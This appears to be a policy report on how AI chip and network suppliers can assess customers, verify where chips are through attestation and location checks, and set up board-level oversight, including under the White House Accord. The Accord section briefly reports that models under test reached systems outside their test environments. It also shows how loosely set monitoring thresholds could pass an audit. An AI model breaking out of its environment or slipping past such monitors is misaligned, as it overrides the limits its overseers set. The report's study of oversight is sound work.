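Nokia lets outsiders examine its process as a member of the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors concerned with privacy and free expression. An accredited assessor reviews each member's policies and a selection of real cases. The board then considers whether the company is applying the initiative's principles in good faith and improving over time. Nokia reports that its third and latest assessment had a positive outcome, and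 that the assessor, AWO, found a "strong human rights culture".

The Global Network Initiative's assessment reviews real cases, which is a much better test than reading a policy, but it has limits. Nokia has a seat on the board that considers the results, though the board also includes people from outside the industry. The findings can also be old by the time they are published. The initiative's *Public Assessment Report* (2023), which covered eleven companies including Ericsson and Nokia, examined cases from October 2019 to October 2021. Because the assessment concerns privacy and free expression, an assessor could approve a supplier that had never asked whether a customer's model might help someone build a weapon.

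### What misuse policies commit a company to

Suppliers' policies on misuse differ most in what triggers action. Nokia promises not to supply technology if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the customer will use it to limit political discourse, block legitimate speech or otherwise contribute to human rights abuses. This standard covers misuse that Nokia should have foreseen before the sale, as well as misuse it knew about.

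Intel's corporate responsibility reports from the early 2020s set a different trigger. If Intel becomes aware of a concern that a business partner is using its products in human rights abuses, it promises to "restrict or cease business" with that partner until it has "high confidence" that the products are not being used this way. This is demanding because the customer has to clear itself once there is a concern. But the wording does not commit Intel to look for such concerns.

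Cisco has traditionally emphasised product design. Its general counsel told Congress in 2006 that it did not customise its products to help governments block information. Falun Gong members who sued Cisco alleged that it had done much more than sell standard equipment. Cisco denies this. A company that keeps such a promise can still sell a standard product to a buyer with a terrible record.

If the buyer discussed earlier ordered more servers after credible reports that it was using them to identify dissidents, Nokia's wording would rule out the sale, because the misuse would now be foreseeable. Intel's wording would require Intel to restrict or stop business with the buyer until the buyer had shown that it was not misusing the servers. A promise not to customise products would not affect the order. A supplier writing its own policy should apply Nokia's test before a sale and Intel's after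 it.

Nvidia has shown that a chip company can restrict the use of hardware it has already sold. In 2017 it changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming cards to prohibit most uses in data centres. The purpose was apparently commercial, since Nvidia sells more expensive chips for data centres. A chip company could also write a licence that prohibits using its chips to track a religious minority, though enforcing it would be harder.

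### Scoring one network sale

Suppose a partly state-owned phone company, in a country whose courts rarely restrain the police, orders switches and servers to run an AI system that predicts network faults. A reviewer could score the order from 0 (little risk) to 3 (severe risk) on each of Ericsson's four parameters. In this illustration, the reviewer approves the order if the total is 3 or less, approves it with conditions if the total is 4 to 6, and refuses it if the total is 7 or more.

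| Order | Product | Purpose | Customer | Country | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment to predict faults | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Approve |
| The same, plus software that stores and searches subscribers' messages | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Conditions |
| The same equipment and software, to find protest organisers for the police | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Refuse |
| Standard equipment for a private firm in a country with strong courts, to find dissidents for foreign governments | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Approve? |

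Adding the message software makes the approval conditional. The obvious condition is to supply the equipment without the software, which returns the product score to 0 and the total to 3. A condition is of little use if it leaves the score unchanged, such as a promise to obey local law in a country where the law allows the abuse.

If the customer wants to find protest organisers, the supplier should refuse the sale, even with the software removed. Removing it would lower the total to 6, but the customer has revealed its aim and could pursue it by running another company's software on the same servers.

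The private firm's order has a total score of 3, the same as the fault-prediction system, although its purpose is far worse. The supplier therefore also needs a rule that any order scoring 3 for product or purpose goes to a senior reviewer, whatever its total.

The method also needs adapting for AI chips. A telephone network may have an interception function that a reviewer can spot, but a general-purpose accelerator has no such feature. The product score should therefore depend more on the size of the cluster and any work the supplier's engineers will do, and the purpose score should depend more on what the customer's model will be able to do.

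### What a supplier can do after delivery

The review should continue after the sale. Ericsson (2024) said in response to a survey on business in conflict zones that it applies its process to existing as well as potential engagements. If a supplier finds a problem, the OECD suggests agreeing with the customer on a plan that has deadlines and measures of progress. Such a plan might require a police force to suspend a watchlist within 30 days and admit an independent auditor within 90.

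The supplier also needs a way to respond if the customer misses the deadlines. A company that runs an AI model as an online service can read the logs and close an account within minutes. A chip in the customer's own building keeps working even if the supplier objects, so most of the supplier's options are weaker.

The other measures depend on the contract. It should list prohibited uses, require the customer to report a change of use, and let the supplier pause deliveries and support without paying damages. Otherwise a supplier that stops shipping on ethical grounds may be in breach. An online service can detect many violations of its terms, but a chipmaker would usually have to learn of them from a journalist, a former employee or a site visit.

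The OECD also suggests restricting services that a system needs to run, such as customer support and updates. An installed chip may need little help for months. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 59% of them due to GPU problems. Even if each of those problems had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 10% of its chips in a year at that rate. If a supplier refused repairs, a large cluster would wear down slowly, and its owner could buy spare parts from a reseller.

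Cutting off security updates is quicker but can harm innocent people. Researchers found new ways to attack the memory of Nvidia's GPUs in 2025 and 2026, and a customer without the latest fixes and advice would stay vulnerable to them. Intruders might steal patients' records from a hospital that rents part of the cluster, or steal the model that worried the supplier.

Withholding security fixes may also be illegal in the EU once the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027. The OECD's suggestion about updates makes no exception for security fixes, but suppliers should still provide them. They can withhold new features, performance improvements and engineers' time if they release security fixes separately from other updates, which the Act requires anyway where technically feasible.

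Future deliveries are a chipmaker's best leverage, and the OECD recommends linking them to the customer's conduct. A supplier could split an order for 20,000 accelerators into four batches and release each one only if the customer has kept to the terms. Withholding a batch is a weaker measure than closing an online account, because the customer keeps the batches it already has. It also has no effect on a customer who never planned to order again. Leasing the hardware would give the supplier a right to take it back, though the supplier might need a court to enforce that right.

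Suppliers can act together to stop a rejected customer from switching to a rival, but competition law limits how. If three switch makers privately agree not to sell to a particular company, they may be organising an illegal boycott. It is safer for them to publish a common questionnaire and common criteria, then each decide separately whether to sell. The OECD advises asking the competition authority when in doubt and being open about the arrangement, although openness does not make an anticompetitive agreement legal.

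A supplier can suspend the relationship while the customer fixes the problem, and end it as a last resort. The OECD also accepts that a supplier may withdraw without first trying to reduce the harm, if it sees no feasible way to do so or the harm is severe enough. Nokia describes leaving an extreme-risk country in phases after conditions there deteriorated, taking into account the effects on network users and the safety of its staff.

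A supplier that withdraws stops giving the customer new help, but the installed chips keep running, and the supplier may lose its limited view of how they are used. If a supplier can't withdraw, the OECD recommends that it keep monitoring the customer and revisit the decision when circumstances change.

### Making supply depend on a safety policy

A sales review designed to catch surveillance would probably miss a dangerous AI model. A start-up in a democratic country that orders standard accelerators would be rated low risk on product, customer and country, even if it planned to release a model that could attack power stations. A chipmaker could supply the developers of the most capable models only if they publish a safety policy. The policy would state which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what results would make the developer stop, and who decides.

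No leading chipmaker is publicly known to sell on this condition. The nearest precedent is that the US government licenses some chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its own customers. A sale can therefore depend on a buyer's internal procedures, although here a government sets the condition and can punish violations.

The strongest argument for the idea is that developers constantly need new chips. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. If total capacity grew at the same rate, a developer with 5% of it would have about 2.5% nine months after its deliveries stopped, and 2% after a year. It could keep using its old chips but would soon fall behind its competitors.

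The condition would also require little extra from the largest developers, because California already requires them to publish a safety plan. But it could cover developers who train equally large models and fall below that law's revenue threshold, and some to whom the law does not apply.

But a reckless developer can publish a policy as easily as a careful one, so checking only that the policy exists would not screen out reckless developers. If the chipmaker also judged the policy's quality, critics could object that suppliers are the wrong judges, especially of rival developers. A dominant chipmaker that refused to supply a rival could face a competition case even if its safety concerns were sincere.

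Many developers also rent chips from cloud operators, so the condition would have to be in the operator's contract, and the operator would have to apply it to its customers. The largest operators buy so many chips that they could refuse the condition or threaten to order more from another designer.

A modest version still seems worth trying. The chipmaker could set a threshold based on cluster size, apply it to its own model-building team as well as to customers, and leave an independent body to judge whether developers follow their policies. The contract would let the chipmaker hold the next delivery if that body found a serious breach. Developers would then face a consequence for breaking their public promises, which they often don't under voluntary safety policies. A law could do the same more fairly and would not depend on the chipmaker's willingness to lose a sale.

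### What a supplier owes the people harmed

A supplier that contributed to a harm owes a remedy for its part in it. The OECD says the remedy should aim to restore people, where possible, to the situation they would have been in without the harm. The options it gives include compensation, medical care, legal and social services, and public acknowledgement of the facts.

Suppose a supplier tuned a face-recognition system for a police force with a known record of abuse, and the police used it to jail 30 peaceful protesters. The supplier can't release them, but it can stop maintaining the customised parts, give the protesters' lawyers evidence of what the system did, help pay for their defence and medical care, and compensate them for its share of the harm. It should also press the police to provide the rest of the remedy. The OECD says a remedy should be proportionate to the harm but gives no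 formula for dividing the cost, so a supplier that wants to be fair should let someone independent decide its share.

Companies have a reason to avoid this, because admitting they contributed to harm could help someone sue them. But after *Cisco v. Doe* closed one of the main routes for foreign victims to sue in US courts, a supplier's own complaints process may be the only realistic option for some of them. Nokia takes such complaints through its ethics line, which outsiders can use anonymously.

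Complaint channels may not reach the people who need them. Ericsson's compliance line is open to outsiders, and the company received 1,153 reports in 2025, but it recorded none under human and labour rights. Ericsson also describes its Sensitive Business process as a way to provide remedy, but a review before a sale can't compensate anyone for what happens later. Someone in prison is unlikely to know which company made the equipment that led to their arrest, or to have access to its website. A supplier should accept complaints from local rights groups and lawyers on a prisoner's behalf, and help them find out whether its equipment was involved.

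## Deciding what checks to build into the hardware

After a sale, a supplier relies mostly on inspectors, buyers and complainants to find out where its hardware is and what it is doing. Chips and network equipment could provide some of this information directly, through features that researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some need only a software update, while others would take years to design into new chips.

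*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main options following a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The table lists options from least to most intrusive, and most of its readiness ratings are Ansari's.

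| Mechanism | What it would show | Who would hold the data | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | The owner and the checking service, usually the chip designer's | In commercial use; needs research to withstand a hostile government |
| Location check | The chip's greatest possible distance from a known server | Whoever runs the servers, such as the supplier or a government | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
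| Report on linked chips | How many chips worked together as a cluster | The data-centre operator, who could send an auditor a signed summary | Operators have their own records now; signed reports from the hardware need research |
| Proof of training | How much computing a model took, and on which data | The developer, with an auditor checking samples | Needs research |
| Renewable licence | The chip has permission to run | Whoever issues the licences | Needs research |

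### Identity and attestation

The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip when making it. The chip uses the key to sign a report on its firmware, and a server compares the report with the approved version of the firmware. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, and CNAS notes that Google uses a similar method to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres.

Companies developed attestation for security, but it also helps against diversion. A smuggler who replaces a chip's label does not change its key, and a non-working replica cannot sign anything. Attestation doesn't show where the chip is or what it is computing, but the other mechanisms depend on it because a location report is useless if it might have come from a different machine.

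### How a location check works

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), which gives a simple bound:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

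If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km through fibre there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit. The chip is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Some links are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

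If the Malaysian data centre in the earlier example of a 2,000-server order is 300 km from a checking server in Singapore, a reply through fibre would take at least 3 ms. A reply within 10 ms would rule out Hainan, the nearest large part of China, even on the cautious figure, because Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. But it would not prove that the chip is in the right data centre, or even in Malaysia, because Jakarta and southern Thailand are also within 1,000 km of Singapore.

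A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, which would include Hainan, or it could be nearby on a congested network. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. It can also use several servers, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip was outside China only if the chip's reply came within about 1.4 ms. Networks and chips may not be that fast, in which case the supplier might have to inspect the site instead.

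Some chips will not reply. They may have been smuggled, but they may also be broken, in storage, or on a network the owner keeps off the internet. The supplier should decide in advance how long a chip can go without replying before someone contacts the owner. The supplier also needs other ways to find out who is renting a chip, because a Chinese company can use one in Malaysia without moving it.

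The main advantage of a location check over an inspection is that it can cover every chip. The Malaysian order contains 16,000 chips. If the buyer secretly sold 1% of the servers, an inspector who sampled 30 of them would probably miss the sale. A daily location check would find that about 160 chips had stopped replying or were replying too slowly.

Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, a small fraction of the $340 million Malaysian order. Chips can't yet resist every physical attack, but Ansari argues that such mechanisms needn't be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is the standard for nuclear inspections.

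### Linked chips and proof of training

The size of a chip's cluster is a clue to whether the chip is running a chatbot or helping to train a dangerous model, which its location does not show.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between the components of a cluster. Only devices with the right keys could then exchange data, and a record of the keys would show which devices had worked together. Switches and network cards could contain part of the mechanism, so the proposal matters to Cisco, Arista and Broadcom as well as to accelerator designers.

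It would take 760 H100s about ten years to reach the threshold in California's law on large models. A reliable report that a customer never linked more than 1,000 of them would therefore be good evidence that it wasn't training a model that large. This evidence will weaken as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

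The same mechanism could limit a cluster's size as well as report it. CNAS suggests this might allow sales to buyers the US government only partly trusts. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, and finds no published analysis of which limit would prevent training leading models but still permit legitimate scientific computing.

Proof of training would provide more detail. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An auditor later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and checks that the result matches the next set of saved weights. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a version in which the chip's firmware would also record fingerprints of the weights, so the developer could not easily invent a training history afterwards. To keep the model secret, the auditor and the developer could run the checks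 on a cluster that both trust.

Repeating parts of a training run could take a lot of computing. If a run of 10²⁶ operations has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 30 of them, the audit takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly three months on 1,000 H100s. As with the inspector's sample of 30 servers, the auditor would very probably catch a developer who had falsified a tenth of the records. Ansari describes the methods as still at an early stage.

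If a supplier only wants to know whether a developer ran a particular safety test and what the score was, a proof produced with confidential computing might be enough. But the proof might have to cover thousands of chips working together, and somebody would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

### Licences that must be renewed

A chip with a renewable licence works normally only while the licence is valid. The licence could last for a set time or cover a set amount of computing. In one design that Ansari describes, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel has sold a product based on a similar principle, Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock processor features.

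Another design would spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Space on the chip is therefore not the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary metering, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began now, enough chips would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034.

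CNAS says that a licence does not have to give anyone the power to shut down a chip at will, and it does not recommend such a power. The owner of a chip with a one-year licence can rely on the chip for that year, but after that, refusing to renew the licence has the same effect as a shutdown. The length of the licence and who can refuse it therefore matter more than what the mechanism is called. CNAS suggests that governments and companies might have to agree jointly to issue a licence.

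### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), the original proposal included a requirement for location verification and an assessment of ways to stop unauthorised use, which critics called a kill switch.

A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted. But the definition includes periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the department would choose the method, so a supplier might be able to comply without adding anything to its chips. Rehman, who is not a lawyer,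 sensibly argues that inspections should happen at random or at very short notice so that nobody can prepare for them.

The March text also limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", so the dispute over feasibility matters. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that month. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor with a seat on the House science committee, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but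 his account fits with what Nvidia has since built.

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators may have changed the March wording, so suppliers should work from the final text.

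The package contains two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, with White House support, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. The Business Times attributes the change of mood partly to Huang's testimony about smuggling. A federal indictment now also alleges that Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, helped divert AI technology to China.

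### What Nvidia offers voluntarily

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, later named Fleet Intelligence, which customers can choose to install. It sends readings on each GPU's temperature, power, errors and utilisation to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and it cannot change a machine's settings. Nvidia now offers it free to owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs, and has published the code for the part that customers install so they can see what it collects.

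The software can also indicate which country a chip is in, according to a company statement reported by Wccftech. Nvidia at first presented it mainly as a way to keep data centres running well. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling when Reuters asked. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

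Fleet Intelligence works only for customers who install it, and smugglers have no reason to. Its attestation feature works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can monitor the H100 and H200 chips in the Texas smuggling case but can't attest them, because they belong to the older Hopper generation. Nvidia could make the software more useful against smuggling by requiring it in sales contracts for countries with a high risk of diversion. A missing chip would then be a reason to visit the data centre.

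Other companies have built some of the necessary parts. CNAS notes that AMD and Intel chips already have many of the features needed for verification. It also cites Caliptra, an open specification for protecting hardware from an industry group that includes almost every large chip company. Because the specification is open, several suppliers could use the same design and outsiders could examine it.

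### The case for checks in hardware

Proponents want checks in hardware because chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which can be copied at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A rule for them could therefore leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

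Better information about where chips are could also allow looser export controls. CNAS argues that the US government restricts exports to whole countries partly because it can't tell who has the chips afterward. In 2024, CNAS proposed that the government should normally approve exports to some higher-risk countries if the chips had secure location checks, and normally refuse them if not. Honest cloud companies in those countries would then have a reason to want the checks, and suppliers could sell more chips.

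Suppliers should not count on that bargain. Congress is about to adopt location rules in the same package as a ban on selling the best chips to China. Even O'Gara and colleagues, who favour developing these mechanisms, think governments would need extremely high confidence in them before rolling back existing controls.

### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

The best-known case against building controls into chips is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). It argues that a backdoor or kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned how to use it could attack every chip that had it. NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so the damage could be severe.

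The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep copies of the keys so that officials with legal authority could listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, buyers had little reason to choose a phone that their own government could tap, and the project failed within a few years.

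CNAS also treats the Clipper chip as a design to avoid, though it supports location checks. These positions are compatible because a location check tells outsiders only how far away the chip could be, without exposing the owner's data, while the Clipper chip gave them access to private conversations. The Clipper precedent is more relevant to a remote shutdown, which also depends on secret keys held by someone else. A thief who got those keys could use them against the owner.

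### Which objections apply to location checks

A serious objection to any mandatory check is that buyers may lose trust in the chips. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip, and that Nvidia denied there was one. A chipmaker would find such suspicions harder to answer if the US government actually required a location check in its chips. Some buyers might choose Huawei or another rival, even if they had nothing to hide. Publishing the design would reassure some of them, but probably not a government that already distrusts the United States.

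Privacy is a smaller problem if the check is well designed. A bound of 1,000 km doesn't identify a building or a user. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check needs, including how busy each GPU is. That information goes to Nvidia, which also builds AI models, so a rival developer might reasonably prefer the location check. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use some hardware mechanisms for surveillance, so the law or the contract should limit what the verifier collects and how long it keeps the data.

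Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but the owner of a chip with a compulsory location check would know about the check and be unable to refuse it. That is a real drawback for the owner, though suppliers already impose similar conditions when they require inspections. Any new software can also contain security flaws, but an attacker would gain much less by breaking a check that only signs random numbers than by gaining the ability to switch chips off.

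### Which objections apply only to shutdown

The danger to hospitals and other essential services comes from the power to disable chips. A location check, which measures distance, creates this danger only if the chip stops working when the check fails. Some proposals, known as "region locking", combine location checks with disabling, and the objections to both apply to them.

False alarms do more harm if the check disables chips than if it only reports them. Suppose that on an average day 0.1% of chips fail the check for innocent reasons, such as maintenance or a network fault. In the Malaysian data centre, that would be 16 chips. If the check only reports them, somebody emails the operator, but if it disables them, the operator loses 16 working chips that day, and each loss could interrupt a job running on thousands of others.

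A shutdown power also raises concerns about sovereignty, because one government could threaten to turn off another country's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers this political objection harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would reduce the danger, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### What to build first

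A chip designer should offer attestation and a software location check now, and require both by contract where diversion is likely. It should keep the location service separate from performance monitoring and store little more than the chip's identity, the result of the check and the date. It should also pay outside researchers to look for flaws. If a check fails, the contract should provide for a call to the operator, then an inspection, then a hold on the next delivery, with the chip still working throughout.

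To prepare for reports on linked chips, network vendors can give their switches and network cards identities that a server can verify. They should agree on a common format with the chip designers, since a report that covers only one company's equipment would miss part of a cluster built from several companies' equipment.

Suppliers should wait to build remote shutdown into their hardware, because the technology is years away and a supplier that built it alone would take on a power that even many supporters of hardware checks don't want it to have. Research money is better spent on proof of training, which a supplier such as Nvidia or Google could try on its own models before asking customers to accept it.

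## Setting up oversight inside the company and showing it to outsiders

A failed location check is useful only if somebody at the supplier has to act on it. Companies usually divide that duty among a board committee, a senior executive, a review team and an outside auditor, supported by a system for reporting incidents. Large hardware suppliers already have most of these for their accounts or product security, so they mostly need to extend them to cover harm that customers do with the products.

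### Who does what inside the company

The board committee needs a written remit, which should cover the risk that customers use the company's products to do serious harm to people, whether or not the sale was legal. A remit that says only "AI and technology risk" could be met with a yearly talk on cyberattacks. The members should be directors who don't work for the company. Every quarter they should see how many orders the review team flagged, held and refused, and each case in which a manager overruled the team.

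Directors of US companies also have a legal reason to set up such a committee. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. A court might take the same view of a chip designer whose board never discussed export controls. A claim over lawful misuse by customers would be harder to make, because directors' duty of oversight mainly concerns obeying the law.

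The committee's remit should also set out who makes decisions about a customer when the chief executive has a personal tie to it, as Jensen Huang of Nvidia did with a former executive of Megaspeed. The simplest rule is that the chief executive declares the tie and the committee decides instead.

Below the board, one named executive should be accountable for the whole process. The general counsel or the head of compliance could fill this role, provided their bonus does not depend on sales. If a council of eight managers shares the job, each can assume that another is handling a difficult customer.

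The review team needs the power to hold an order without asking permission. Suppose a $500 million order arrives six days before the end of the quarter, and the team learns that the buyer's last model broke into another company's servers. If a hold needs the finance director's signature, it probably won't happen that week. A workable rule lets the team hold any order for 30 days. Only the named executive can lift the hold early, and the executive must give the board committee the reasons in writing. A supplier that builds models needs the same rule for releases. Mistakes there are harder to undo because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

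Reports of harmful use tend to be mishandled because suppliers designed their reporting channels for security flaws. A human rights group might write to a switch maker's security address to report that police are using its equipment to find dissidents. The security staff check the switch for flaws, find none and close the case. The supplier can fix this by adding a category for harmful use, sending those reports to the review team and setting a separate deadline for replies.

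An outside auditor should choose cases from the full list of orders. If the company supplies only the orders that its team reviewed, the auditor can judge those decisions but will miss any order that a salesperson failed to flag. The auditor should report to the board committee, since the executive who runs the process has an interest in a favourable result.

### The White House Accord

Nvidia has promised to set up several of these parts for its AI models. On 29 September 2026, Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump also signed it, along with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Google (Sundar Pichai), OpenAI's president (Greg Brockman), and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. According to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’*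 (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg drafted the text and Huang helped win support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the Accord, but their companies did not sign.

The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that the way it does so should earn the trust of its customers and of the public. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, commit themselves to four "layers" of control:

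1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
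3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the wording about hacking followed a series of incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

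The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December after meeting the six companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
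| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to have met as a committee and checked whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

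A more specific weakness of the audit is that each company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor has to assess whether they work as intended. For example, a company could set its monitoring to alert staff only after a model has tried to break into ten outside systems. If the alert reliably arrives then, the control works as intended, and the auditor could approve it. Common minimum standards would help, but the January deadline is for each company's internal standards, and the auditors are due to be in place a month earlier.

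Even so, the deadlines give outsiders specific things to check. In February 2027 an investor can ask Nvidia who its auditor is, which directors sit on the committee and whether it has met. A company that has missed the deadlines will find it harder to avoid answering these questions than a general question about its values.

### What the Accord leaves out about chip customers

All four commitments concern a company's own models. The Accord does not require Nvidia to ask whether a developer ordering 50,000 accelerators has an auditor, or to do anything if that auditor resigns in protest. Nvidia sells chips to many developers that have not signed, and the Accord does not require it to treat them differently from signatories.

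The opening declaration is broader than the commitments. Accelerators are Nvidia's "own technology" too, so one could argue that Nvidia has promised to develop them safely and in a way that earns the public's trust. But the rest of the text doesn't specify what that would involve. A chipmaker could also use the same sentence to argue that a customer's model is the customer's technology and therefore the customer's responsibility. That argument would not excuse the chipmaker under the OECD's guidance, since a supplier can contribute to harm done with somebody else's system.

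Nvidia could close much of this gap at little cost, because it already has to set up a board committee and hire an auditor. The committee could also oversee chip sales, and the auditor could examine a sample of large orders.

AMD, Broadcom, Cisco and Arista did not sign the Accord. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Nvidia but none of these four. This doesn't count heavily against them, because both the Accord and the policies are meant for developers of the most capable models. AMD and Cisco have released only fairly small models, and Broadcom and Arista mainly sell equipment.

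Cisco signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2024, a Vatican-backed statement that commits signatories to principles such as transparency and accountability. It requires no auditor or board committee and sets no deadlines. None of the four companies is publicly known to have promised an outside audit of how its customers use AI hardware.

### How Nvidia assesses its own models

Nvidia had a process for assessing the risks of its models before the Accord. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an earlier set of voluntary promises by AI developers, called for frameworks with assigned roles and enough resources to carry them out. Nvidia's framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025).

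While designing a model, staff score it from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts. The highest of the three scores becomes the model's risk level, which determines who has to approve it. Nvidia gives these examples, among others:

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shops, entertainment | Detecting objects, translation | Only answers requests | Engineers record test results |
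| 2 | Finance, education | Generating text or speech | Agent that behaves predictably | Engineers record test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport | Discovering molecules | Agent that behaves less predictably | Engineers record safeguards and test results, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Defence, security | Identifying people biometrically | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Head of the business unit approves a detailed assessment |
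| 5 | No example given | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | An independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, approves a detailed assessment |

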